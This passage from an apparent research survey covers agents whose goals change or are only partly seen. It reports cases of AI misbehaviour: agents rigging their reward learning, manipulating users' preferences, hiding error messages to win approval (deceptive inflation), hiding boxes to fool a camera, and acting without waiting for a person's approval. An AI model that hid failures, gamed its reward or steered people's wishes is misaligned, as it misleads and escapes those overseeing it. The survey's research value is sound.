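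*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) similarly distinguishes a goal that a user communicates badly from one that changes, and adds that an agent's reply may cause a change that the user never mentions. The wording of a message rarely settles which of these has happened. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) represents a task as a set of short goals, and each revision as an edit that adds, deletes or replaces one. These edits are enough to work out the latest description, but replacing "discard" with "store" fits a clumsy describer, an auditor and a misleading robot equally well.

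### How a description ages

An agent that assumes a fixed goal gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence. To see what happens without that assumption, suppose that each day has a 5% chance of some event, such as the auditor's letter, that makes the describer decide afresh. The chance that no such event has happened after *n* days is 0.95ⁿ, so an instruction two weeks old still holds with probability 0.49. If it no longer holds, the robot falls back on what it knew before anyone spoke, which was a 40% chance that the describer wants the boxes discarded. Its belief is then

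P(discard after *n* days) = 0.95ⁿ × *p* + (1 − 0.95ⁿ) × 0.4,

where *p* is the probability it gave to discarding on the day of the instruction. Suppose the describer said "throw them out" so plainly that *p* was 1.

| Age of the instruction | Chance that it still holds | Chance that the describer wants the boxes discarded | Value of discarding | Value of storing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 100% | 10 | 6 |
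| 2 days | 0.90 | 94% | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 days | 0.86 | 91% | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 7 days | 0.70 | 82% | −0.9 | 6.7 |
| 14 days | 0.49 | 69% | −8.4 | 7.2 |

The robot can act on this instruction for two days. From the third day, it does better to store the boxes, even though the instruction was clear and probably still holds. If the robot can phone to ask, and phoning reduces its payoff by 1, it should phone after one day, when discarding is worth 8.2 and asking first is worth 9.

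An instruction to store the boxes doesn't expire in this way. The robot would store them even if nobody had told it anything, so the instruction's age doesn't change what it does. Age matters most for steps the robot can't undo, and it should confirm an old instruction just before such a step, not when it starts the job.

How quickly an instruction expires depends on the rate of change, which the robot would have to estimate. At 1% a day, it could discard the boxes for ten days. The robot can also learn from silence. If the describer would report nine changes out of ten, two weeks of silence raises the chance that the instruction still holds from 0.49 to 0.93, and the robot can go ahead. But the robot learns nothing from silence if the describer never reports changes, and *Beyond Oracle Communication* warns that users may express only part of a change unless somebody asks.

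The same model gives a rough way to tell a correction from a change. After hearing the vaguer "clear out", the robot thought there was a one-third chance that the describer wanted the boxes stored. If "keep the boxes" comes the next day, the chance that the describer used to want them discarded is only about 6%, so the message is almost certainly a correction. If it comes two weeks later, that chance is 44%, so the robot shouldn't conclude much from it about how the describer uses words.

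### When the agent can choose the answer

In this model, the goal changes for reasons outside the robot's control. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it, and that can affect what they learn.

The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child will collect a reward of 10 after adopting the goal of becoming a banker, but only 1 after adopting the goal of becoming a doctor, which is harder to satisfy. The child can choose which parent to ask.

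A learning process, in their sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after any history of actions and observations. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle the reward function, and the agent's actions only help it find out those facts. Formally, each possible environment μ must come with fixed probabilities P(*R* | μ) for the reward functions *R*, and the agent's belief after a history *h* must be

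P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over the environments. A process is *riggable* if the agent can change, by its choice of actions, which reward function it will learn on average. The child's process can be either, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process |
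|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each may say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row, the child asks the mother because her answer is easier to satisfy. The child learns nothing by asking, since the child already knew both answers. A storeroom robot with two managers could likewise ask the one whose wishes took less work.

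When the parents answer independently, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker". But if they disagree, the child's goal depends on which parent it asked, so no fact about the world determines the right career. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this can matter. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its reward function normally rewards a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

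A riggable agent may even accept a loss under every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because doing so leads to a reward of 9 and asking the father leads to 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of every riggable process can be relabelled so that the plan the agent rates best is worse than another plan under every one of them.

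They also trained simple agents on a small grid where each step lowered the reward by 0.1. An agent asked a parent by walking to them, and the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the banker's money, because only hearing the answer would change its reward function. It scored 9.5, when it could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, it scored each outcome by the average of the two reward functions, so it took the money and scored 4.9, although the doctor's reward function alone would have given it −0.1.

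A riggable agent can have a reason to avoid finding out the answer to a question about its goal, because the answer changes the standard by which it scores the result. This is a different failure from asking too late or too seldom. An agent with a fixed but unknown goal never expects to do worse by getting an answer, as long as asking uses no time or resources.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a remedy that resembles Bostrom's sealed envelope, whose contents the agent can't influence. An agent that must maximise whatever reward an envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. If its goal is instead what the envelope would have contained then had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. On the grid, agents built this way didn't ask pointless questions or avoid useful ones.

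The storeroom robot could similarly aim for what the describer would have wanted if the robot had said nothing. It would then still respond to the auditor's visit, and it would gain nothing by lying about the tip. But it would have to estimate what would have happened if it had stayed silent. It would also ignore the describer's decision to keep a box if the describer made that decision because the robot truthfully reported that the box contained family photographs.

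Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Letting people revise the goal protects them against a bad first description, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence the revision. To avoid this, designers would have to decide much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### When the person really changes

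A person may come to want something different because of what an agent did, and sincerely prefer it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a decision process in which the reward function can change at every step. The person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including their beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action *a* can affect both the state of the world *s* and the person:

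T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

This is the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to θ′. The model doesn't determine which θ to use when judging the result. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best under every θ the person could reach.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. He scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment would therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, since the total is positive by the third step. That seems clearly wrong, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in another story with the same mathematical structure. The numbers would also fit a child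 who hates the first piano lesson and loves the rest. An agent that knew only the payoffs couldn't distinguish the two cases.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
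| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | The system can hold them to old wishes, or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their wishes develop as they would have without the system | Inaction is often the only plan allowed |
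| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The system is less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and the system may still move the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Inaction is often the only plan allowed |

Existing recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to the real-time objective, and chatbots trained on people's judgements of finished answers come close to the final objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on such judgements could help explain flattery and deception, because a rater whom the chatbot has won over gives it a good score.

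Holding to the initial reward function looks safer because changing the person no longer counts as a gain, but the system can then work against what the person comes to want. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one, with a reward of −10 per step. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him to stay, however unhappy he is. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wishes, it would draw him back whenever he began to lose interest.

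Having the system plan fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help either. The system would leave Bob alone if it planned only one or two steps ahead. But clickbait raises a user's interest immediately and damages their trust later, so a shortsighted system uses it when one that plans further ahead would not.

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability. A plan is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among such plans, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In the storeroom, if leaving the boxes alone is worth 0, storing them is the only plan that beats doing nothing under both goals, so the robot stores them. But it would store them even for a describer who has always wanted them gone, as long as something could conceivably make the describer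 want them kept. In Bob's case, the only acceptable plan is to do nothing.

### Earlier wishes or later ones

Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant always obeys her latest wish, it can't help her resist temptations she foresees, but if it always holds her to the first one, she can't release herself even after her doctor says she has recovered.

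A person's later wish should carry a lot of weight, since they will live with the result and usually know more by then. It should carry less if the agent caused the wish, or if the person had expected it and asked the agent to resist it. So when a wish was formed seems to matter less than how the person came to have it. A reasonable default would be to follow the latest wish unless the agent caused the change by deception or the person set a limit in advance. But somebody still has to decide how long such a limit lasts and what would be a good reason to lift it.

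Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't settle this. Its reward functions score what happens but can't directly represent a preference about becoming a different person, which Alice's first request partly expressed. Better information about people wouldn't be enough either, since the dilemmas arise even though the model assumes every reward function is known. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive account of the best action exists when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

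The storeroom robot faces this choice even with a fresh instruction. The ageing table also applies forwards in time, so if the describer plainly asks the robot to throw the boxes out today, there is a 69% chance that they will still want them gone in two weeks. Discarding is worth 10 by today's wish but −8.4 by the wish the describer will have when they next look for the boxes, and if that later wish is the one that matters, the robot should store them. People can usually decide to throw away their own things, so a robot that always acted on the later wish would be overprotective. It could reasonably mention the auditor's visit if it knew about it, and then do as the describer said.

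### Interrupting an agent at work

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which tests how language-model agents handle revisions in the middle of a task. It has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, a language model wrote an altered first request and a follow-up message that restored the original meaning. The message might add a missing detail, correct a wrong one, or withdraw a condition the task didn't need. The researchers checked every message by hand to make sure the task depended on it.

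They first let each agent work on the altered request to see how many actions it took. They then replayed that run, stopped it partway through (at 60% by default), inserted the message and let the agent continue. The table gives the share of tasks in which each agent met the final request, with and without the message, calculated from the paper's counts of successes and failures.

| Model | Detail added: without / with message | Detail corrected: without / with message | Condition withdrawn: without / with message |
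|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% / 55% | 2% / 54% | 30% / 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% / 44% | 4% / 41% | 26% / 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% / 38% | 5% / 37% | 18% / 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% / 30% | 2% / 26% | 16% / 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% / 27% | 1% / 26% | 20% / 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% / 22% | 2% / 18% | 13% / 19% |

Agents that are never told a detail is wrong almost never succeed, so the middle column shows that agents do use the correction. Most that succeeded did so within about ten more actions. The message mattered less when it withdrew a condition, presumably because an answer that meets an unnecessary condition is sometimes still right.

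In one failure, a user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent could acknowledge the message and had updated its description of the task, but it didn't update the work it had already done. It left the old starting point in the map's search box and reported times for the wrong route.

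It's harder to tell how much an interruption hurts performance, because the comparison runs received only the altered request and the results don't include agents that had the full request from the start. An agent that succeeds 55% of the time after an interruption might have done no better without one. Zou and colleagues also conclude that smaller models cope worse with late interruptions than large ones. But their timing table gives identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four interruption points. This looks like a copying error, so the conclusion needs checking.

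*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in conversations where a customer moves from one goal to another. Its 315 tasks cover banking, airlines and shops. In a typical task, a simulated bank customer proves their identity, asks about recent transactions and then disputes a charge. The benchmark measures how many turns the agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, use a relevant tool and achieve the goal. It also scores overall success, with 45% of the weight on taking the right actions, 30% on following rules of behaviour and 25% on passing on the right information.

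On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the goal changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it achieves nothing. An agent that rightly hands over a problem it can't solve therefore counts as having failed to recover. Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o but had a higher success score, 69.9% against 59.5%. On new retail tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 88% of the changes, but 89% of its tool calls were redundant by the benchmark's measure, often because it looked up the same information again.

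Some of these figures are uncertain. The appendix has no recovery result for Gemini on the new airline tasks, and Claude's success score on new retail tasks is 61.6% there but 79.6% in the main text. All three models are also well out of date.

### Revisions that undo finished work

Neither benchmark tests the hardest case in the storeroom example, in which the describer says "keep the boxes" after half of them have gone to the tip. Zou and colleagues specify that their interruptions don't invalidate progress already made. Each message leads back to the task the user supposedly wanted from the start, so InterruptBench tests corrections, not changes of goal. In AgentChangeBench, the customer's next goal usually adds to the last one without contradicting it, and the customer often announces the change. Rana and colleagues list unannounced changes and conflicting goals as future work. Both benchmarks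 also fix the changes in advance, so the agent can't cause one.

*When Users Change Their Minds* is stricter about old instructions. It grades agents on the user's current goals and includes a withdrawn request only if obeying it would change the grade. But it grades the final output, which the agent can usually rewrite.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, address finished work directly. They sort an agent's actions into four classes by what it would take to undo them:

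- Actions that change nothing, such as reading the labels on the boxes, need no undoing.
- Reversible actions, such as moving a box into the van, have an exact opposite.
- Compensable actions, such as booking a skip with a cancellation fee, can't be undone exactly, but a further action can make the result acceptable.
- Irreversible actions, such as taking a box to the tip, have no remedy, or only one that is prohibitively expensive.

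If a revision conflicts with a compensable action, the agent has to do extra work to put it right. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new description, however well it plans. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they show why a better model wouldn't solve the problem. Giving the agent tools whose effects it can undo would help, as would leaving irreversible steps until late in the job.

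When a revision arrives, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The agent returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed where it can, and plans again from there. This removes the conflict, which a later restart point would leave in place, without discarding good work from before it. They tested the method in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated jobs, such as arranging a trip, where each revision contradicted something the agent had already done. The method did about as well as starting again from the beginning and wasted about one-fifteenth as many steps.

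The tools in these tests were simulated, and each had a label giving its class. Outside a test, an agent may have to find out for itself which actions it can undo, and these can change while it works. For example, the tip might keep the boxes until the evening collection, so a robot that hears "keep the boxes" at noon could still fetch them.

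## When neither the agent nor the describer can see the whole situation

Even when the robot knows that the describer wants every box stored, it may not be able to see whether a box remains behind the shelving. The describer, who is at home with a photograph of the floor, can't see that either.

### Rewarding what the agent sees

A designer could reward the robot for what its camera shows, say 1 point for every minute in which the floor looks empty. Loading the boxes into the van takes an hour, while pushing them behind the shelving takes ten minutes. Over an eight-hour day, the robot earns 420 points if it loads the boxes and 470 if it hides them. Unlike the faulty sensor in the shower, the camera works perfectly, but the floor looks the same in both cases.

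In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Turner argues that scoring images more carefully wouldn't help. He imagines a wise and moral person scoring each camera image after long thought. This person couldn't sensibly score a black image without knowing what else was going on, or a picture of people dying without knowing whether it was faked. Many situations produce the same image, so they would all get the same score.

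Whether such a reward leads to good behaviour therefore depends on what else the agent can do. A comment on the post describes an agent that is supposed to gather blue blocks and is rewarded for seeing blue. The reward works well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. Similarly, the reward for an empty floor might work in a storeroom with no shelving. A designer has to check both the reward function and what the agent could do in its surroundings.

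Turner's argument assumes that the agent sees only part of the world, plans far ahead and finds the best plan, and that its reward depends only on the present observation or the last few. He strongly suspects that his conclusion is true but doesn't prove it, and he thinks the problem is probably less severe when observations are detailed. The problem disappears if the agent sees everything, at least in a deterministic world with finitely many states, because some reward function there makes only desirable behaviour optimal. The argument also doesn't cover methods that score whole sequences of observations, such as a film of the robot's day, which might show it pushing the boxes behind the shelving.

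Another commenter suggests rewarding the agent for the state of the world as its own model represents it, instead of for what it sees. A robot that has hidden the boxes still believes they are in the room, so it gets no reward for a floor that only looks empty, and it has a reason to check behind the shelving. Turner replies that the agent's model would need a clean boundary around the thing the designer cares about, and the commenter agrees that a slightly wrong boundary could lead to strange results under heavy optimisation. The designer would have to make sure that the storeroom robot's concept of "stored" matched the describer's.

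### Judges who see only part

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, a system learns a reward function from their choices, and the agent trains to maximise it. Standard analyses assume that these people see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they see only part of it.

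In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world and the person sees only a series of observations *o*, such as the lines of a log. From these, the person forms a belief B(*s* | *o*), the probability that events took the course *s*. Let *G*(*s*) be the true total reward for that course of events. If *s* happens and the person sees *o*, they value it at

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | *o*) × *G*(*s*′),

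where the sum runs over every course of events *s*′ that the person considers possible. They prefer one example to another with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × *D*)), where *D* is the difference between these values and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A system that assumes the person saw everything will learn *G*_obs and treat it as the true reward, so the agent learns to do what looks best.

Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the policy that really is best:

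- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent's behaviour looks better than the reference, and the person overestimates it by more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the agent's behaviour is worse than the reference, and the person underestimates it by less on average.

Overjustification can do harm even though the person ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes, but spends the whole hour proving how much they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

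They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best isn't the best, the best policy doesn't look best, and each state always produces the same observation. For any policy, the apparent value minus the true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the trained policy than for the best one, because the trained policy looks better and is worse. The person must therefore overestimate the trained policy more or underestimate it less. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result with a single evaluation error. An inferior policy can look best only if the error in its favour exceeds its loss in true value.

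### A hidden error message

In the main example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1. The agent can then stop, or try to install CUDA, which lets programs run on the graphics card. Success is worth a further 10 and failure −5. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, and a hidden failure is worth, say, −6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. The user's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure.

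The table shows the results for two sets of numbers.

| After installing the driver, the agent | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true value | Apparent value | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

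In the first case, the agent should try to install CUDA and log any error. But when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user assumes a 50% chance of success, worth 1, and a 50% chance of a hidden failure, worth −5. The user values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. This behavior, called deceptive inflation, continues until the user thinks a log that doesn't mention CUDA is more than 83% likely to hide a failure.

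In the second case, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop. But the user is so suspicious that stopping looks worse to them than failing openly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the installation anyway, which is overjustification.

So the user can't fix the problem by being more suspicious. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best, but no level of suspicion leads RLHF to select it, because hiding errors always looks better to the user. If the agent stops, the user always gets a log that doesn't mention CUDA, whereas if it hides errors, they get such a log only when the installation fails and otherwise see a success.

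The gap between appearance and truth would close if the user knew exactly how the agent chooses its actions and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

### Recovering the true reward

The learning system could instead take account of what the person can't see. Suppose the describer wants the boxes stored and sees only a photograph of an empty floor. They think there is a 90% chance that the boxes are in storage and a 10% chance that they are at the tip, so they value the photograph at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, compared with 0 for an untouched room. A system that knows these beliefs can infer the 4 from enough comparisons. However, rewards of −2 for storing and +58 for discarding would also give 4, and would lead the robot to throw everything out. If the describer sometimes also sees a receipt from the storage depot, the system can learn that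 storing is worth 10 and then work out that discarding is worth −50.

Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the person's beliefs, the system can recover the true totals except for a constant, which doesn't matter, and a change from a set they call the ambiguity. This set contains every change to the totals that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever the person sees. If the only such change is zero, the system can recover the true totals up to the constant.

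The system can't recover the true reward totals in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's comparisons reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function could add a huge bonus for success with errors suppressed, subtract a matching amount from ordinary success, and still fit every choice the user makes. An agent that maximised it would suppress errors. In a companion example, the agent may install NumPy, a Python library, and a log that doesn't mention NumPy means either success or no attempt. The system can recover the true totals in this case because other logs provide enough information to separate the two.

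Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person, using two settings for each. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that knew the person's beliefs found it in three of the four settings. In one of those three, the theory predicted ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. When there is ambiguity, a system that models the beliefs correctly can still end up with a worse policy than one that ignores them.

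The method requires someone to know what the person believes, and people don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes behaviour by its relevant features. In one case it discusses, people watched videos of a robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system with a model of this mistake could attribute their approval to grasping, which is what they believed they saw. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs, across everything they might observe, cover all the combinations of features that can occur, but the designer still needs a good model of those beliefs.

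The examples with logs are deliberately small, but there is some evidence from trained language models. Two experimental studies from 2024, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, found that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people (both cited in Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*).

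### Hiding things for the person's benefit

An agent that hides errors to win approval is pursuing a faulty reward. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goal would ever hide anything. They use a partially observable assistance game, in which both players may see only part of the world. Each player has a set of possible observations, and a rule O(*o*ᴴ, *o*ᴬ | *s*′, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴬ) gives the probability that the human sees *o*ᴴ and the assistant sees *o*ᴬ after their actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴬ lead to state *s*′.

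Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, so no method is fast in every case. Each player has to plan for what the other might have seen. If they share everything they know, the game reduces to an ordinary POMDP, which is probably easier to solve though still hard.

In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and has a 50% chance of success. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when CUDA works and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, because it gains from the person's better decision, not from approval.

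Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the person more information. They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the person plays optimally, but they find three reasons for an assistant to interfere in other cases.

An assistant can have a reason to interfere with what a person sees when it knows something it can't say. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it can communicate only by removing items from the list, it should remove the incompatible versions, even if the person plays optimally. This reason disappears if the assistant can tell the person what it knows, although real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand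 them. It also depends on how narrowly one defines interference. A person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because the shortened list shows which versions will work. When interference is defined this way, for whole policies, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without it.

An assistant may hide information from a person to learn what the person prefers. Suppose someone choosing between two computers on a shared cluster cares a lot about whether the machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about the brand. If both available machines have ordinary processors, the choice reveals only the preferred brand. The assistant could disguise one as a graphics machine to learn which type of processor the person prefers, then use that when it later schedules jobs. It has no need to do this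 if the person can state the preference. In theory, it also has no need if the person plays optimally, because the two could agree on a code in which picking the first machine means "I prefer graphics processors", but Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible.

**The person makes mistakes.** Suppose a command has two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. The person makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. When β is 1, they get 3.93 on average with the summary, because they compare an average of 4 with 0. They get 3.86 with the manual, because they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1. Neither side has private information in this example, so a conversation wouldn't remove the reason to prefer the summary. A person who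 always chose correctly would do equally well with either document.

The assistant's interference needn't give the person false beliefs. If they know how the assistant behaves, they can allow for it and still assign accurate probabilities, though they will be less certain. But the disguised machine works only because the person takes the list at face value. Most people would probably object to being misled this way, even by an assistant with the right goal, and the shared reward doesn't include that objection unless the designer adds it.

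In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a simulated person chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can hide products but can't talk. When the assistant saw none of the second numbers, every product it hid lowered the average result. The more of them it saw, the more products it was worth hiding. When it saw two and the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself. With a more careful person, it did better to hide fewer, because hiding a product also wastes what the person knows about it.

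An opponent can be another reason to withhold information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies contests between an attacker and a defender who both hear what an AI system reveals. In some of them, the system can help the defender fully without helping the attacker, but only by withholding part of what it knows. In others, merely having a well-informed system on the defender's side leaves the defender worse off, because the attacker changes tactics in response.

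### Waiting for approval from someone who knows less

In the original off-switch game, the person knows what the proposed action is worth, so the robot loses nothing by waiting for the person to decide. Garber and colleagues show what changes when each side knows something the other doesn't. In their File Deletion Game, an agent has code that would delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

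| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits for approval. A person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 from the code and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and approves. The average over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Suppose the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The person still refuses with version 1.0 and approves with version 2.0. The pair also gains the 3 from legacy code on version 1.0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies has as high an average.

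Letting the agent report which kind of code it has would be better still. The agent could then always wait, and the person would approve only the two combinations with positive values, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that whichever side knows everything the other knows can safely make every decision. The person can therefore do so if the agent can pass on everything it has seen.

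An agent doesn't always wait more often when the person knows more, as a second version of the game shows. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| Value of running the code | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, they refuse version 1 and approve version 2. The agent then does best to wait for the person's decision with both types of code, for an average of 1. If the person sees the full number, they refuse version 1.0 and approve 1.1 and 2.0. These decisions are right for code B, but for code A the person wrongly blocks version 1.0, which would gain 1, and wrongly allows version 1.1, which loses 2. The agent therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, for an average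 of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited. Seeing the full number improves the person's decisions overall but worsens those about code A, and the agent knows when it has code A.

Giving the agent less information can also make it wait less. Suppose there are two equally common types of code, and waiting is better than acting by 1 with the first type but worse by 3 with the second. An agent that can tell them apart waits with the first and acts with the second. If it can't tell them apart, it has to do the same thing with both, and acting is better on average.

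Limited communication has similarly uneven effects. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the agent one more message to send changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. In other games, the agent waits less if the person can send fewer messages. If both sides play optimally, more information or more messages never lower the best average result. But a person who doesn't consider why the agent is asking can do worse after learning more.

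When the agent acts alone in these games, it does so because that is better for the person, as measured by the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may not capture everything the person wants, and that avoiding shutdown to increase it would then be a concern. A designer who required approval every time in the File Deletion Game would lower the average payoff by 0.75 to guard against the payoff being mistaken. Requiring approval would not lower the average payoff if the agent could report the type of code, so a full report is the better remedy where it is possible.

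The results come from constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The games last one round, asking for approval doesn't reduce the payoff, the person is rational, and both sides share a payoff and know the rules. Even with these simplifications, finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so real agents may not find it.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) allows more than one round. The person privately knows their preferences, and the AI system privately knows something about how good its proposals are. The system chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Asking can therefore correct the current action and change what each side believes later. To separate these two effects, the model assumes that actions don't change the state of the world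 for later rounds, so it can't represent a robot that throws out the boxes in the first round and has none left to store in the second.
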